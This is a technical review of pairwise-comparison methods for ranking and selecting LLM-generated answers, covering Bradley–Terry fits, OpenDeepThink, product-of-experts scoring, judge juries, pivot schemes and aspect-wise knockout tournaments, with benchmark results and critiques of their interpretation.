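| CodeContests | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The leads are about the same with and without comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from the model writing better programs. Practice at comparing may have taught it to notice errors while it writes. Singh and colleagues also found that accuracy was 4.2 to 6.1 points lower when the model trained on pairs of solutions it had written before training began, instead of its current ones.

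## Ranking from a sample of the pairs

V1-Infer uses earlier results to decide which solutions to compare next. A simpler approach is to draw the pairs at random and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for some solutions facing stronger opponents than others. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) does this for competitive programming, where a program either passes hidden tests or fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions to each problem, compares them and rewrites most of them, without running any code. As in V1, the model ranks its own solutions.

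In each round, the judge compares every solution with four others drawn at random, and the order within each pair is also random. The judge names the solution more likely to pass, or declares a tie, and writes one sentence about each solution's main strength or flaw. If both look wrong, it picks the one that needs fewer changes. The system then ranks the 20 solutions with a Bradley–Terry fit. It keeps the top five unchanged, drops the bottom five, and has the model rewrite the top 15 with the judge's comments in the prompt, which brings the total back to 20. After three such rounds, the judge compares each solution with ten others, and the system submits the one with the highest Bradley–Terry strength.

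### Allowing for the strength of opponents

A Bradley–Terry fit looks for strengths that reproduce each candidate's results. For a candidate with strength s, the model expects this many wins:

expected wins = sum over the opponents it met of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − opponent's strength)))

The fit adjusts all the strengths until this number matches each candidate's actual number of wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty. A tie counts as half a win.

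Raw win rates ignore who the opponents were. Suppose solution X met four weak solutions and solution Y met four strong ones:

| Solution | Strength of each opponent | Results | Win rate | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 3 wins, 1 loss | 75% | 0.1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 wins, 2 losses | 50% | 1.0 |

X won three quarters of its matches, which implies a strength about 1.1 above that of its opponents, or 0.1. Y won half of its matches, so its strength equals that of its opponents. Under the model, Y has a 71% chance of beating X, although X has the better win rate. In practice, the opponents' strengths are also unknown, and the fit estimates them at the same time from their own matches.

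The model corrects for which opponents a candidate met, not which ones it beat. If two candidates met the same four opponents and each won twice, they get the same strength, whichever opponents they beat. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the model as giving more credit for a win over a strong opponent. When every candidate meets every other, the fit ranks them in the same order as a count of wins, so it can change the order only when some pairs are missing.

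*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) compared Bradley–Terry rankings with win-rate rankings, using five older open models that each ranked sets of 16 summaries of the same news article. With a fifth of the possible comparisons, the Bradley–Terry rankings correlated with human ratings about 2 points better than the win-rate rankings did (33.1 against 30.8 for Llama2-13B, where 100 is perfect agreement). With all the comparisons, the two methods performed almost identically.

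The fit cannot correct wrong verdicts, and with four matches, each verdict has a large effect on the fitted strengths. If Y had won once instead of twice, its strength would have been −0.1.

### Where the 285 calls go

Each comparison involves two solutions, so 20 solutions with four opponents each make 40 comparisons, not 80.

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Write 20 solutions | 20 |
| Three rounds of 40 comparisons and 15 rewrites | 165 |
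| Final ranking, ten opponents each | 100 |
| Total | 285 |

Judging all 190 pairs in each of the four rankings would have raised the total to 825 calls. Calls within a step can run at once, so the process has only eight sequential steps: one to write, two in each of the three rounds, and one for the final ranking. At about 200 seconds per call, the eight steps take roughly 27 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues tested how many opponents a solution should have by judging all 780 pairs among 40 solutions to each of ten hard problems, then simulating smaller samples. With a budget of 120 calls for both writing and ranking, it was best to write 20 solutions and give each ten opponents, the same as in the final ranking. With larger budgets, the best number of solutions grew somewhat faster than the best number of opponents. Ten problems are too few to treat this as a general rule.

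### Choosing a solution and improving it

The tests used 192 problems, 73 from the website Codeforces and 119 from a national olympiad training programme. The hard problems in the table are the 64 on which at most 35% of the first solutions were correct.

| Stage | Calls so far | All problems (%) | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no ranking | 1 | 61 | 11 |
| Top-ranked of the first 20 | 60 | 72 | 23 |
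| After one round of rewriting | 115 | 80 | 42 |
| After two rounds | 170 | 79 | 42 |
| After three rounds and the final ranking | 285 | 83 | 50 |
| At least one of the first 20 correct | – | 83 | 50 |

Choosing among the first 20 solutions raised accuracy by 11 points, and the later steps added another 11, mostly from the first rewrite. The last 170 calls, more than half of the total, added only three points.

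A perfect ranker would have scored 83% by choosing from the first 20 solutions, without any rewriting. The full procedure only matched that score, and it did so partly because rewriting made the ranker's choice easier. On the hard problems, 36% of the final solutions were correct, compared with 11% of the first ones. Picking at random from the final set instead of the first would have raised the score by 25 points, and ranking added 14 more.

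The researchers credit the denser final ranking with the last gain on hard problems, from 42% to 50%. But the solutions also went through a third rewrite between those two measurements, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The judge's comments did help with rewriting. In a separate test on 500 programs, the model repaired 48 of the 306 wrong ones when it rewrote them without comments and 74 when it had comments from four comparisons. It broke four of the 194 correct programs without comments and six with them. Criticism accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and praise had almost no effect.

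### 86% against 59%

Zhou and colleagues explain their choice of pairwise comparison with a test on 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct program and one wrong one. Comparing the two programs was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for judging each program separately with a yes or no.

These figures reflect different standards. A comparison counted as right if the judge picked the better program, which random guessing would do half the time. A pair of separate judgments counted as right only if the judge accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct programs but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones, which is the overrating described earlier.

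The published figures are enough for a fairer comparison, in which the separate verdicts are used to choose one program from each pair:

| Separate verdicts | Share of pairs | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the correct program | 59.2% | always |
| Accepts both | 37.2% | half the time |
| Rejects both | 3.0% | half the time |
| Accepts only the wrong program | 0.6% | never |

Breaking the ties at random gives 59.2% plus half of 40.2%, or about 79%. The advantage of comparison is then about 7 points instead of 27. The advantage could be a little larger, because the comparison prompt also allows ties and the paper doesn't say how it scored them.

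Repeating the separate judgments breaks many of the ties. The researchers had the judge assess each of the first 20 solutions 14 times and chose the one with the most yes votes. On the hard problems, this picked a correct program 26% of the time, slightly more often than the 23% from comparing random pairs of the same solutions, but it took 280 judging calls instead of 40.

The paper's strongest evidence for pairwise comparison comes from a system with a similar total budget that rewrote each solution separately six times, then judged each one separately eight times. Its final solutions were almost as good (33% correct on the hard problems, against 36% for OpenDeepThink), but the solutions it chose were correct 41% of the time, against 50%. The paper attributes the nine-point gap entirely to better selection, though part of it may come from OpenDeepThink's slightly better solutions. The paper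 also reports that OpenDeepThink solved 27 hard problems that the other system never solved reliably, while the reverse was true of one problem. That count is stricter on the other system, which gets credit only if every solution tied for first place is correct.

### Losses on Humanity's Last Exam

On a sample of 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the same procedure lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked answer from 58.5% to 54.3%. It used 12 candidates per question and two rounds of rewriting. The rewriting raised the accuracy of the most common answer, which is the one self-consistency picks, by 3.1 points.

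| Field | Questions | Before rewriting (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 | 56 | 61 |
| Computer science and AI | 15 | 67 | 64 |
| Biology and medicine | 7 | 43 | 57 |
| Physics | 6 | 33 | 50 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8 | 75 | 50 |
| Other | 10 | 70 | 40 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method helps where answers are objectively checkable and hurts where judgment is subjective. This explanation is plausible, because a ranker with bad preferences discards good answers in every round and passes misleading comments to the rewriter. But the losses are only two questions in the humanities and three in "other", and the gains are only one question each in biology and physics.

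More comparisons would probably not have prevented the decline. The final ranking compared each answer with ten of the other 11, covering 60 of the 66 pairs. The ranking before rewriting compared each answer with only four others, yet it led to better choices.

### Each comparison as evidence about a difference

OpenDeepThink records only which answer won each comparison. Liusie and colleagues also use the judge's probability, in a method called a product of experts. Each comparison is an "expert" that gives a probability distribution over the difference between two answers' scores. The method multiplies these distributions to find the set of scores that best fits all the comparisons.

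In the simplest version, each distribution is a bell curve of the same width, centred on p − ½, where p is the probability that the judge gives to the first text. A 90% verdict for A over B suggests a lead of 0.4. The best scores are then those that minimise the squared errors:

sum over comparisons of ((score of A − score of B) − (p − ½))²

Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance against B, B a 70% chance against C, and A an 80% chance against C. The suggested leads are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. These cannot all be true, because the first two imply that A leads C by 0.6. With C fixed at 0, the best scores are 0.1 for B and 0.4 for A, which put each lead 0.1 away from its suggested value.

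No trial and error is necessary, because least squares has an exact solution:

scores = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ m

Here m lists the suggested leads, and W has one row per comparison, with 1 for the first text, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. An extra row fixes one score, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The straight-line rule also limits the damage from overconfidence, since raising the judge's stated probability from 90% to 99% moves the suggested lead only from 0.40 to 0.49.

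Correcting for position bias takes only a small change to the method. Llama2-7B gave the first text an average probability of 78%, so the method subtracts 0.78 from its probabilities instead of 0.5. A probability of 85% then counts as a lead of 0.07 for the first text. With this correction, asking about each pair in one order worked about as well as asking in both orders, and often better when there were few comparisons.

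The same mathematics gives a rule for choosing the next pair. With A now standing for the matrix (WᵀW)⁻¹, the uncertainty about the difference between texts i and j is proportional to:

A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij

The rule is to compare the pair whose difference in score is most uncertain. Suppose the judge has compared four texts in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and the third with the fourth. The estimated difference between the first and fourth texts depends on all three comparisons, each with its own error, so the judge should compare those two next. This version of the rule doesn't use the results so far, so a user can plan every pair before making any calls. A Bradley–Terry version also gives priority to texts with similar scores, as Swiss pairing does, but it has to refit the scores after every comparison.

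Planning the pairs this way helped less than using the judge's probabilities. With a fifth of the comparisons, using the probabilities raised the correlation by 1 to 6 points over a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses. Planning the pairs instead of drawing them at random added another 0.5 to 0.8 points. Buvanesh and colleagues similarly found that random opponents did about as well as Swiss pairing.

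### When 2% of the comparisons is enough

According to the abstract of Liusie and colleagues' paper, 2% of the comparisons can give results similar to using all of them when the set is very large. The researchers ranked 1,056 stories in one test and 658 reading-comprehension questions by difficulty in another. The scores mostly settled after ten comparisons for every text, which for the stories is about 2% of the 557,040 pairs. The researchers collected only 200,000 comparisons, so the benchmark for "all" was also a sample.

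With 16 summaries, using a fifth of the comparisons gave results within about 2 points of the full result for four of the five judges, and within 4.5 points for Mistral-7B. The number of comparisons per candidate matters more than the share of all pairs. For 20 candidate answers, 2% of the pairs is about four comparisons, but linking all the answers together takes at least 19.

A small sample can also be enough because the judge's own errors limit how accurate the ranking can get. When Llama2-7B ranked the stories by coherence, ten times as many comparisons raised the correlation with human ratings only from 41.3 to 41.6. More comparisons bring the ranking closer to the one the judge would give from all the pairs, which in this case agreed poorly with human ratings.

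The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a workaround in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. GPT-5.5 compared two attempts at a task and wrote out its reasoning, then Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning and supplied probabilities for the scores. Accuracy rose from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores to 80.1%. But the whole-number scores tied on 10.9% of pairs, and each tie counted as an error. Breaking those ties at random would have given about 80.4%, so adding the second model was no better than random tie-breaking.

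### Juries of rankers

When several rankers judge the same pairs, averaging their probabilities gives a weak judge as much say as a strong one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. Their model, BT-sigma, adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/σ))

A small σ means that the judge responds sharply to differences in strength. If A leads by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer A 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 should do so 62% of the time. The fit estimates the strengths and every judge's σ together. If a judge's verdicts keep contradicting the common ranking, the fit gives that judge a large σ, which reduces its influence. With a single judge, σ is not informative, because changing it has the same effect as stretching the scale of strengths.

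Qian and colleagues tested a jury of eight small open models on news summaries (SummEval) and conversational replies (Topical-Chat). The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over four qualities such as coherence.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, each judge calibrated on human ratings | 50.2 | 58.4 |
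| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| BT-sigma, wins and losses only | 48.3 | 60.2 |

BT-sigma gained just over a point from weighting the judges. It also did slightly better than temperature scaling, although the researchers fitted the temperatures to the human ratings in the test data. On SummEval, however, the judge Gemma-2-9B alone scored 50.4 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The jury's practical advantage there was that nobody had to know in advance which judge was best.

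Correcting for position bias may account for much of the larger gain, from replacing averaging with Bradley–Terry, since Qian and colleagues describe averaging the two orders of each pair before the Bradley–Terry fits. The paper attributes the gain to imposing one consistent ranking. But the two methods produced the same order in Liusie's tests with all the comparisons, and they would have done so here if both had used the same probabilities for every pair.

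The reliability estimates measure consistency more than correctness. On SummEval, a judge's estimated reliability (1/σ) had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely its preferences formed cycles, and 0.72 with how well its rankings matched people's. If two judges put the answers in the same order, the one that gives more extreme probabilities gets a smaller σ and more weight, even if it is overconfident.

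This method can't detect errors that the judges share. Suppose three of four judges prefer longer answers and the fourth judges by correctness. The three agree with each other and rarely contradict themselves, so the method can fit their verdicts well by giving longer answers higher strengths, and it rates the three as reliable. The fourth loses influence because it contradicts the common ranking, even though it is the only one judging by correctness. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement doesn't mean that shared biases are gone.

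*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies a similar idea to marks. It estimates how lenient each judge is and how strongly the judge's marks respond to quality, and it gives almost no weight to a judge that marks at random. Ahn proves that the method's advantage over a plain average grows as the judges differ more in reliability. The proof assumes that, given an answer's true quality, one judge's mark gives no information about another's. This assumption fails when judges share a mistake. A version for pairwise comparisons matched or beat the existing methods in Ahn's tests.

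### A ring, then a few pivots

Kwok and colleagues propose a sample that is partly random and partly guided by results. They put the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours, so that it appears once in each position. The k candidates with the best averages become pivots. Every other candidate then meets all the pivots, and the pivots meet each other. Before removing repeated pairs, N candidates need this many comparisons:

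N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 candidates and three pivots, the total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons. Up to six of these repeat pairs already compared in the ring, which leaves at least 68 distinct pairs, compared with 190 for all pairs. The researchers tested this method on 20 attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.

| Method | Share of all pairs judged | Tasks solved (%) |
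|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no ranking | 0% | 52.6 |
| V1-Infer, smallest budget | 11% | 64.6 |
| Ring and one pivot | 20% | 65.8 |
| V1-Infer, three times the smallest budget | 32% | 65.6 |
| Ring and three pivots | 36% | 66.2 |
| Ring and nine pivots | 73% | 67.1 |
| All pairs | 100% | 67.4 |

Judging every pair gained 15 points, and judging the first 11% of the pairs gained 12 of them. After that, the method and the number of comparisons made little difference. The ring with three pivots scored about half a point higher than V1-Infer with a similar number of comparisons, a difference equal to half of one task.

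The method chooses the candidate with the highest average preference, without a Bradley–Terry fit. To calculate each preference, it rescales two candidates' scores to between 0 and 1 and puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. Even the widest possible gap therefore counts as only 0.73 of a win, so one overconfident verdict can't dominate the result as it can in V1-Infer. But averages have the weakness shown in the example of X and Y. Pivots face the whole field, while other candidates face mostly pivots, which are stronger on average. A good candidate that happens to have two strong neighbours in the ring may miss becoming a pivot and then face harder opponents than the pivots do.

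The scheme saves little when there are few candidates. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose each command that an AI agent runs in a terminal, with eight candidate commands and four pivots. The formula gives 30 comparisons, more than the 28 possible pairs, and removing repeats leaves 22 to 25. This saves three to six calls, but the agent has to wait for two stages of judging instead of one.

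Pairwise comparisons did help a small model, TMAX-9B, choose among its own commands. It completed 50.0% of tasks when it generated one command per step, 51.0% when it chose from a list of eight, and 54.8% when it compared the eight in pairs. The pairwise judge generated about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 for choosing from the list. Having the judge answer only A or B, without reasoning, raised the success rate further and cut the estimated cost of the whole run by a fifth, but the same change lowered success for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Using a stronger, independent ranker helped much more. TMAX-9B completed 68.0% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the list in a single call per step.

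## Weaker judges comparing one aspect at a time

TMAX-9B gained most when a much stronger model chose its commands, but strong rankers are expensive. In November 2026, Hannah Guan and Yilun Du tried weaker judges in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. The judges are mostly smaller than the models whose answers they compare, and each looks at one aspect of the answers, such as logic or the handling of units. Their method, APT, runs a knockout tournament in which the judges' votes decide each match. APT outperformed the other methods on almost every task. But when the judges simply answered "which solution is better?", the knockout mostly did worse than judging each answer separately.

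### Approval by aspect

APT builds on BoN-MAV, which Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du introduced in *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025). In BoN-MAV, each judge looks at one answer at a time and approves or rejects it on one aspect. The system returns the answer with the most approvals. The same model can serve as several judges, with one prompt for checking the solution step by step, another for rephrasing it and a third for finding edge cases.

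Lifshitz and colleagues made 20 such judges from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini and kept the most useful ones for each subject. Both models are weaker than GPT-4o, but when the judges chose among 16 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 68.3% to 76.3%. Its accuracy on programming fell from 94% to 92%.

Yes-or-no votes produce ties. Five judges can give an answer only six different totals, from zero to five approvals, so at least two of any eight answers must tie. A judge may also approve an answer because the aspect it checks is irrelevant to the problem. In one example, the judge for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert.

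APT uses the same kind of aspects but shows each judge two answers. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same answer both times. A judge can also declare no preference. The answer with more votes advances, and a coin toss settles a tie.

### Two matches

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name a square that a black rook can legally move to. The wrong solution moves the rook from h7 to h5, although Black's own pawn on h6 is in the way. The right solution moves it to the empty square h8. All five judges vote for the right solution, which is the only correct one among the eight candidates and later wins the knockout.

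The vote was closer on a geometry problem from the AIME competition. A triangle has its corners on a circle, and the task is to find the length of a chord. The wrong solution mistakenly squares a ratio, then adds two chords as if they lay end to end along one side of the triangle, and gets 6. The right solution gets 100/13. Three judges catch the errors, the units judge abstains, and the edge-case judge accepts the squared ratio and votes for the wrong solution, so the right solution wins by three votes to one. It was one of two correct solutions among the eight candidates, and both reached the final.

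### Results on five tasks

Guan and Du had three models write eight answers to each problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, and GPT-5 mini judged those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HLE consists of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In Chess Validity, the model must name a square to which a given piece can legally move. In Chess Optimality, it must find White's best move, and the chess program Stockfish scores the resulting position in pawns.

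The table gives percentages correct, except for Chess Optimality. "Generic knockout" replaces the five aspects with five votes on which solution is better.

| Task and writer | Self-consistency | Approval by aspect | Generic knockout | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
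| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Chess Validity, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Chess Validity, GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Chess Optimality, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Chess Optimality, GPT-5.2 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

With Qwen3-8B included as a writer and a trained scoring model as another rival, APT had the best score in 14 of the 15 combinations of writer and task. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chess Validity, where self-consistency got one more problem right out of 300. APT's lead over approval by aspect was statistically significant in seven of the ten rows above. It was not significant for either writer in those rows on HMMT, where the lead was three or four problems out of 93, or for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AIME, where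 almost every answer was right.

Guan and Du report the largest gains on Chess Optimality and expect APT to help most with open-ended tasks. The chess scores are weak evidence for this because they put Qwen3-8B (0.59 with self-consistency) far above Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.03), which is implausible. The scoring rule may be responsible, because an illegal move scores 0, which is higher than any legal move scores in a losing position. A forced mate also counts as 100 pawns, so a single mate in a set of 300 positions would shift the average by a third of a pawn, more than the gap between any two methods for Gemini.

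### Five generic votes did worse than approval

The generic knockout used the same judge, bracket and number of queries as APT, but it scored below APT in all ten rows. It also scored below approval by aspect in nine of the ten, although approval makes fewer queries, so comparing answers in pairs was not enough here to beat judging them separately. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, the generic knockout got 69.33% and approval got 78.00%, a difference of 13 problems out of 150. Most of the other losses were smaller, and four of the nine were by one or two problems.

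With one generic vote per match instead of five, the knockout was hardly more accurate than a single answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy on Chess Validity rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 96.0%.

Guan and Du attribute the gap to the variety of the aspects. Judges looking for different things make different errors, while five votes on the same question tend to repeat the same error. Consistent with this, going from one generic vote to five added only 0.7 to 3.2 points on the four tasks with right answers.

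Studies that varied the judges found smaller or mixed effects, though their judges scored answers separately instead of comparing them. Lifshitz and colleagues compared varied judges with repeated queries to the single best judge, and the varied judges did better in seven of eight tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, their lead was only 0.4 to 2.3 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that giving the best judge five different prompts lowered accuracy on two of three benchmarks, while using five different models raised accuracy on all three. APT varies only the prompts, not the models. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that a mixed panel was generally no better at choosing proofs than its best member.

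Variety is therefore unlikely to account for all of APT's 13-point lead over the generic knockout on AIME. The wording of the question also changed. Each aspect prompt specifies what the judge should look for and includes an instruction to "think out loud". The generic prompt is not in the published list, so it may have lacked that instruction. Chen and colleagues found that their knockout worked better when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing.

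The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a judge is right. Mahdavi and colleagues gave one judge three prompts for checking proofs. When the judge accepted a proof, it was right 18% of the time with a general-purpose prompt, and 23% and 58% of the time with two prompts written for proofs. A fairer test of variety would compare asking about one aspect five times with asking about five aspects once each.

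Users can also decide what counts as better by choosing and weighting the aspects. Guan and Du added a sixth judge that preferred concise solutions and gave it three votes. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems.

### How this fits with earlier results

Generic comparisons improved V1 and several other systems, but the baseline was usually a single score for each answer. Approval by aspect is a stronger baseline because it gives each answer five verdicts. Repeated separate judgments of each answer can match comparisons, as they did in OpenDeepThink's tests with seven times as many calls.

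*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well a knockout does depends on the scoring method it is compared with. A small judge, GPT-OSS-20B, chose among many models' solutions to competition problems. A generic knockout beat picking the solution with the highest separate score in all 12 settings. But adding up the separate scores of all solutions with the same final answer, then picking the answer with the highest total, beat the knockout in 11 of the 12. Like self-consistency, this method needs solutions whose final answers match.

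The judge's strength may also matter. OpenDeepThink's judge did well with generic comparisons, and it was the same model as the writer, so it was equally strong. A weaker judge may need to be told what to check when a strong judge could work it out for itself. This remains a guess, because Guan and Du did not test a strong judge with the generic question.

Comparison did better than approval at predicting which of two pieces of code people prefer, the reverse of the earlier result. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring each answer separately on a list of criteria did worse than a single generic comparison, which matched the human verdict 60.4% of the time. Comparing the answers on each criterion did better than scoring them separately. The full system, which also drops criteria whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped and learns from past disagreements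 with people, reached 66.3%. The order may have reversed because people's preferences depend on what the other answer offers, while a program's correctness does not.

Both studies got their best results by combining comparison with specific criteria. *SESSE* (2026) does the same with sub-questions that it derives from the judge's past mistakes, and performs about as well as specially trained judges on RewardBench.

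### How weak the judges were

Guan and Du also had the two judge models answer the questions themselves, and both did worse than the models that wrote the candidate answers. With self-consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8% on HLE, compared with 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet when Flash compared a right and a wrong answer by Pro, the majority of its five votes went to the right one 83.7% of the time. A model can evidently recognise better answers to questions it mostly cannot solve. But APT's final score on HLE was only 1.7 points above that of self-consistency, which needs no judging.

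The gap was much narrower on HMMT, where GPT-5 mini scored 25.8% on its own and GPT-5.2 scored 26.9%, so that row is little evidence about weak judges. When Qwen3-8B was the writer, the judge was much stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the writer while keeping GPT-4o as the judge, and found that judging helped weak and middling writers most. If that holds more widely, a fixed judge will become less useful as the writers improve.

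### One small model as writer and judge

APT beat self-consistency and approval by aspect on all five tasks even when one small model wrote all eight answers and judged them, so the gains did not require an independent ranker.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash, approval | Gemini 2.5 Flash, APT | GPT-5 mini, approval | GPT-5 mini, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (%) | 84.7 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| HMMT (%) | 32.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
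| HLE (%) | 10.3 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Chess Validity (%) | 62.0 | 73.0 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| Chess Optimality (pawns) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

As in V1, the judge had written every candidate, so self-preference could do little harm. Whether an independent judge would help remains open, because no outside judge of similar strength ranked the same answers. The main results don't settle this either, because the judges that ranked answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 came from the same model families as the writers and may make the same mistakes.

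### Match accuracy, transitivity and the draw

In matches between a right and a wrong answer, the majority chose the right one at rates from 78.4% (GPT-5.2 on HLE) to 92.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chess Validity). If only one of eight candidates is correct, it has to win three matches to be selected. If errors were independent, it would win all three 48% of the time at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one. Most problems with a correct candidate had more than one, which improves the odds of selecting a correct answer.

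Guan and Du point out that most of APT's failures occurred because the writer produced no correct candidate. On HLE, however, APT also selected poorly. With 16 candidates per question, GPT-5.2 produced at least one right answer to 28% of the questions, but APT chose a wrong answer on nearly half of those.

Individual judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of groups of three answers. Random choices would be transitive in 75% of groups, because only two of the eight possible outcomes among three answers form a cycle. High transitivity makes the result of a knockout depend less on the draw, but it doesn't mean the judgments are correct.

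To test how much the random draw mattered, Guan and Du ran five random brackets for each problem. GPT-5.2's score on AIME ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%, always above approval's 78.0%. On HMMT it ranged from 36.6%, which equalled approval's score, to 40.9%. The HMMT average was 38.1%, so the 39.8% in the main results came from a slightly lucky draw.

The direction of GPT-5 mini's position bias depended on the answers it compared. It chose the first answer in only 32% to 36% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's solutions, but in 68% of those between Qwen3-8B's solutions on HMMT. A fixed correction for each judge would not have removed this bias, so checking both orders was necessary.

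### What the queries buy

A knockout of eight candidates takes seven matches. With five aspects and two orders, APT makes 70 queries, compared with 40 for approval. Each APT prompt also contains two solutions instead of one, so if the solutions are much longer than the problem, APT processes about 3.5 times as much text. Approval can run all its queries at once, while the knockout has three rounds that must run in sequence.

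Guan and Du also tried other tournaments on the 300 Chess Validity problems. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that each tournament achieved. The possible gain is the difference between the accuracy of a single answer (57.3%) and that of a perfect choice among the eight (80%).

| Method | Queries per problem | Correct (%) | Share of possible gain |
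|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one generic vote | 14 | 59.3 | 9% |
| Approval by aspect | 40 | 62.0 | 21% |
| Knockout, five generic votes | 70 | 61.7 | 19% |
| Knockout by aspect (APT) | 70 | 70.0 | 56% |
| Swiss system by aspect | 120 | 70.3 | 57% |
| Double elimination by aspect | 140–150 | 72.3 | 66% |
| All pairs by aspect | 280 | 75.7 | 81% |

In double elimination, an answer is out after two losses instead of one. The Swiss system needed 50 more queries than the knockout and solved one more problem. Judging all pairs took four times as many queries as the knockout and solved 17 more problems. Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the information from judging all pairs. Here it captured about 69% of the gain, so a user who needs the best possible choice among eight answers has a reason to judge all pairs.

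## When comparing does worse than scoring, and when it does better

Guan and Du found that a generic comparison could do worse than judging answers separately, but their test doesn't show why. Style is one possible cause. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found that judges often switched to a losing answer once another model had rewritten it to be more assertive, longer or more flattering. They switched about four times as often when comparing answers as when scoring them. Comparison does clearly better in other studies, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as an error.

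### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six 2023 chatbots. A judge first picked the better of two answers. The researchers then told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer in a different tone but keep every fact and mistake. The judge assessed the pair again, and the verdict had flipped if the rewritten answer won.

One question asks how many people boarded a bus at the start if half of them get off at the first stop and four people get on, then six get off and eight get on, leaving 25. The right answer is 38, but a chatbot answered 15. The assertive version of its answer reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The long version repeats the error in academic language, and the flattering one thanks the user for an interesting problem.

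The judges were two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each flipped 32% to 38% of the time when comparing and 9% to 10% when scoring from 1 to 7. Size made no consistent difference. When comparing, the larger Llama flipped more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen flipped less often than the smaller one.

A flip is not necessarily an error, because the first verdict may have been wrong. The test also had no neutral rewrite as a control. When the judges compared answers, the three styles produced almost the same average flip rate (34.9% to 35.5%), so something common to all the rewrites, such as o3-mini's better prose, may have contributed to the flips. Coarse scores also make flips less likely. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but its scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

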